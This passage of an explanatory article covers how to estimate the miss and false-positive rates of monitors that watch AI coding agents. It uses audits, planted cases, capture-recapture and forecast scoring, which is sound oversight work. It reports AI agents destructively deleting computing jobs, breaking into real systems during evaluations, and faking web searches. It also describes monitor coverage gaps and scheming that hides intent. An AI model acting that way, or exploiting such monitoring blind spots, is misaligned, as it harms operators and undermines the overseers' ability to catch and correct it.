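After launch, the deployer can estimate the false-positive rate by reviewing a random sample of flags. If 100 of a million actions are unsafe, a monitor with auto mode's published error rates (17% of unsafe actions missed, 0.4% of safe actions flagged) raises about 4,083 flags. If a reviewer checks 400 of these at random and finds that 392 were wrong, the estimate is $0.98 \times 4{,}083 \approx 4{,}000$ false positives, or 0.4% of the safe actions.

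The 17 misses are hidden among some 996,000 actions that the monitor did not flag. A random audit of 10,000 of these would find, on average,

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.17 = 0.17 \text{ misses}.$$

About five such audits in six would find nothing at all. To expect even ten misses, reviewers would have to read nearly 600,000 actions.

Finding nothing is also weak evidence. If $n$ independent cases contain no event, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is roughly

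$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if an audit of 10,000 unflagged actions finds no unsafe ones, as many as three in 10,000 unflagged actions could still be unsafe. That is three times the true base rate in this example, so the audit could not rule out that the monitor misses every unsafe action. A test on known unsafe cases is far more informative for its size, but the miss rate could still be about 5% after 60 cases without a miss. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

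### Better ways to find misses

#### Silent running

Before enforcement, a deployer can run the monitor silently, so that it records verdicts without blocking anything. This gives the false-positive rate on real work before any user suffers from it. To estimate a rate $f$ to within $\pm d$ with 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 f(1-f)}{d^2}$$

independent safe actions, or about 15,000 for a rate of 0.4% and a margin of 0.1 points. Steps from the same session resemble each other, so the real number is higher.

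Running the monitor silently also shows what happens after an action it would have blocked, which helps settle doubtful labels. It does not show how agents react to being blocked, and most of the monitor's misses stay hidden. Existing safeguards have to remain in place because the silent monitor does not block any actions.

#### Weighted audits

Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on unflagged actions with high scores. To correct for this choice, they weight each miss they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. If $A$ is the set of audited actions, $z_i$ is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one, and $p_i$ is the chance that action $i$ entered the audit, the estimated number of misses is

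$$\hat U = \sum_{i \in A} \frac{z_i}{p_i}.$$

If $C$ is the number of flagged actions confirmed as unsafe and $\hat U$ is the estimated number of unsafe actions that weren't flagged, the estimated miss rate is $\hat U / (\hat U + C)$. The method requires that every unflagged action has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for review and that reviewers label actions correctly.

Suppose the 17 misses in the example have these scores.

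| Monitor's score | Unflagged actions | Share audited | Reviews | Misses present | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 6,000 | 1 in 4 | 1,500 | 12 | 3 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1 in 100 | 900 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 1 | 0.001 |

The audit finds about three misses in 3,300 reviews, compared with 0.06 for a random audit of the same size. Each miss found near the threshold counts as four, so the estimate is usually around 12, below the true 17. Rarely, reviewers find a miss in the middle group, which adds 100 to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over many audits, but a single audit provides little information about unsafe actions that the monitor scores as clearly safe. Even if 900 reviews in the lowest group find no misses, the rule of three allows for as many as 3,000 there. Using a second monitor's scores to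 choose which actions to review helps if that monitor gives high scores to unsafe actions that the deployed one scores low.

#### Planted cases

A deployer can also insert known unsafe cases into live traffic and count how many the monitor catches, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands in testers' sessions. If the true miss rate is near 17%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 220 independent cases. The estimate applies to real unsafe actions only if the planted ones are equally hard to catch and reviewers can't tell which cases were planted.

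Anthropic tried this on a small scale with the system that monitors its staff's use of Claude, and described the test in its April 2026 risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview. A monitor flags exchanges, then a second stage discards 95% of the flags and passes about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise, in which staff had attacked the monitor, into a day of traffic. The second stage surfaced four of them, but with only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share it surfaces runs from 28% to 99%.

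#### Known incidents

Back-testing means running the monitor on incidents that were discovered by other means. The test must exclude incidents the monitor discovered, since it would score 100% on them by construction. If the monitor catches $c$ of $n$ incidents, the estimated miss rate is $1 - c/n$, assuming the known incidents are as easy to catch as the unknown ones.

The result of a back-test depends on which parts of the system count as the monitor. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. Anthropic's monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass either one on. A back-test of the monitor alone would therefore count two successes for incidents that the whole system missed.

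The list of incidents may also be incomplete. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. That search left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and SecurityWeek reports that further analysis found no other case of comparable or greater severity.

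#### Two independent channels

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many in a second catch carry marks. The same method, capture-recapture, works for unsafe actions if two channels detect them independently. If the monitor finds $n_1$ unsafe actions, employees report $n_2$, and $b$ actions are in both groups, the estimated total is

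$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{b}.$$

The monitor's estimated recall is $b/n_2$, the share of employee reports that it also flagged. Both channels must cover the same traffic and use the same definition of unsafe, and someone must be able to match their reports.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because people and monitors both tend to catch conspicuous actions. Suppose again that there are 50 conspicuous and 50 subtle unsafe actions, and that the monitor misses 10% of the conspicuous ones and 50% of the subtle ones. If employees notice 40% of the conspicuous ones and 4% of the subtle ones, the monitor finds 70, employees find 22, and on average 19 are found by both. The estimated total is 81 and the estimated miss rate is 14%, less than half the true rate of 30%. Channels that work in different ways, such as transcripts and server damage reports, are more likely to be independent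 than two groups of people reading the same logs.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of trajectories. Tarre reports that it raised no highest-severity alerts on real conversations and that it flagged every interaction employees had reported through other channels. It covered more than 99.9% of traffic.

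These numbers are good evidence that people can handle the alerts. Even if the total was only ten million trajectories, about one in 10,000 led to a moderate alert. The monitor also found incidents that employees had not reported, so it added to what the existing channels caught.

The figures do not establish a low miss rate. If a monitor flags every incident that employees reported, then $b = n_2$ in the capture-recapture formula, so the estimated total equals the number the monitor found and the estimated number of misses is zero. That estimate would be right only if employees were as likely to notice subtle misbehaviour as obvious misbehaviour. The account also does not say how many reports there were. If there were 20, then by the rule of three the miss rate could still be as high as about 15%, even on the kinds of incidents employees notice.

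The absence of highest-severity alerts is similarly limited as evidence. If the monitor catches a share $R$ of such cases, no alerts in $n$ trajectories implies a true rate of at most about $3/(nR)$. With ten million trajectories and $R = 50\%$, that bound is six in ten million. But nobody knows $R$ for the behaviour this severity level is meant for, such as coherent scheming, in which an agent might hide its intentions. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure miss rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and attacks.

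### Measuring the whole pipeline

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, reviews the public evidence and concludes that outsiders cannot judge how effective the monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic is. It points out that employees may report only obvious cases, and that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer.

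GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection. It also asks for attacks that resemble what a misaligned model might really do. The three shares can be multiplied:

$$P(\text{escalated}) = P(\text{monitored}) \times P(\text{reviewed} \mid \text{monitored}) \times P(\text{escalated} \mid \text{reviewed})$$

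If a company monitors 90% of its traffic, 70% of monitored attacks reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of those, then the system catches about 57% of attacks. The same monitor might have scored 95% on a benchmark that tested only whether it flagged attacks.

Coverage can be the weakest factor. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the Anthropic monitor that reads both prompts and answers covered 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest. A second monitor, which reads only the model's output, covered much of the agent traffic in full. The cyber incidents that contributed to a higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If each exchange independently has a 0.2% chance of selection, the monitor has about a 10% chance of reading any part of an incident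 lasting 50 exchanges.

ai.rud.is also describes an agent that deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster while working entirely outside the monitoring. Staff discovered it through the damage. A forecast for all the company's agents has to count such an action as a miss, even though no monitor ever judged it.

### Scoring the forecast

A deployer can test a forecasting method by recording the forecast before launch and comparing it with what happens. The record should state the target quantity, the interval, the monitor's version and how the deployer will measure the outcome.

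Williams and colleagues ran a test of this kind for a related quantity, the rate at which a chat model misbehaves. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026 and revised them in April, before looking at the outcomes. They then applied the same graders to real conversations from the second and third weeks after release. Their measure of error is the ratio of the forecast rate $\hat r$ to the real rate $r$, whichever way round is larger:

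$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r}, \frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases analysed in retrospect, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. In 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and the forecast was 1.7.

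Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Their forecasts were closer than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better on the registered overall measure. They did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and were closer in 8 of those 11 categories. A forecast of a monitor's error rates needs the same kind of baseline, since reusing last quarter's rates takes no effort.

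The researchers traced the errors by changing one thing at a time. To remove the difference in traffic, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment instead of the previous model's. Any remaining gap came from the simulated environment, which caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI had named both changing traffic and imperfect reconstruction as problems when it published the pilot estimates with the model.

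For a forecast given as an interval, the score should penalise both wide intervals and wrong ones. If a 95% interval runs from $l$ to $u$ and the outcome is $y$, a standard score, with lower values better, is

$$(u-l) + 40\,\max(l-y,\,0) + 40\,\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The factor 40 is $2/0.05$. Suppose one team forecasts a miss rate of 13% to 21% and another forecasts 5% to 25%. If the real rate is 17%, the teams score 8 and 20. If it is 23%, the first team scores $8 + 40 \times 2 = 88$ and the second still scores 20. One outcome can reflect luck, so the comparison is meaningful only over many strata or releases. The live miss rate is also an estimate, so the deployer should check whether a small overshoot is within that estimate's margin of error.

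The false positive rate is the best one to check first because it can be measured within weeks. If the deployer in the first example forecast 0.40% and measures 0.90%, they can replace the forecast's assumptions with live data one by one.

| Calculation | False-positive rate | Increase | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.40% | | |
| Test error rates with the real traffic shares | 0.63% | 0.23 points | Production work was 10% of actions, not 4% |
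| Live error rates, first attempts only | 0.70% | 0.07 points | Safe work was harder to judge than the test cases |
| Live error rates, all attempts | 0.90% | 0.20 points | Agents retried safe commands after wrong blocks |

New test cases would address only 0.07 points of the error. Fixing the largest part requires a better estimate of where the agents will work, and fixing the part due to retries requires a clearer refusal message and a closed-loop test before the next launch. The same steps work for misses, with live error rates measured on cases planted in each stratum.
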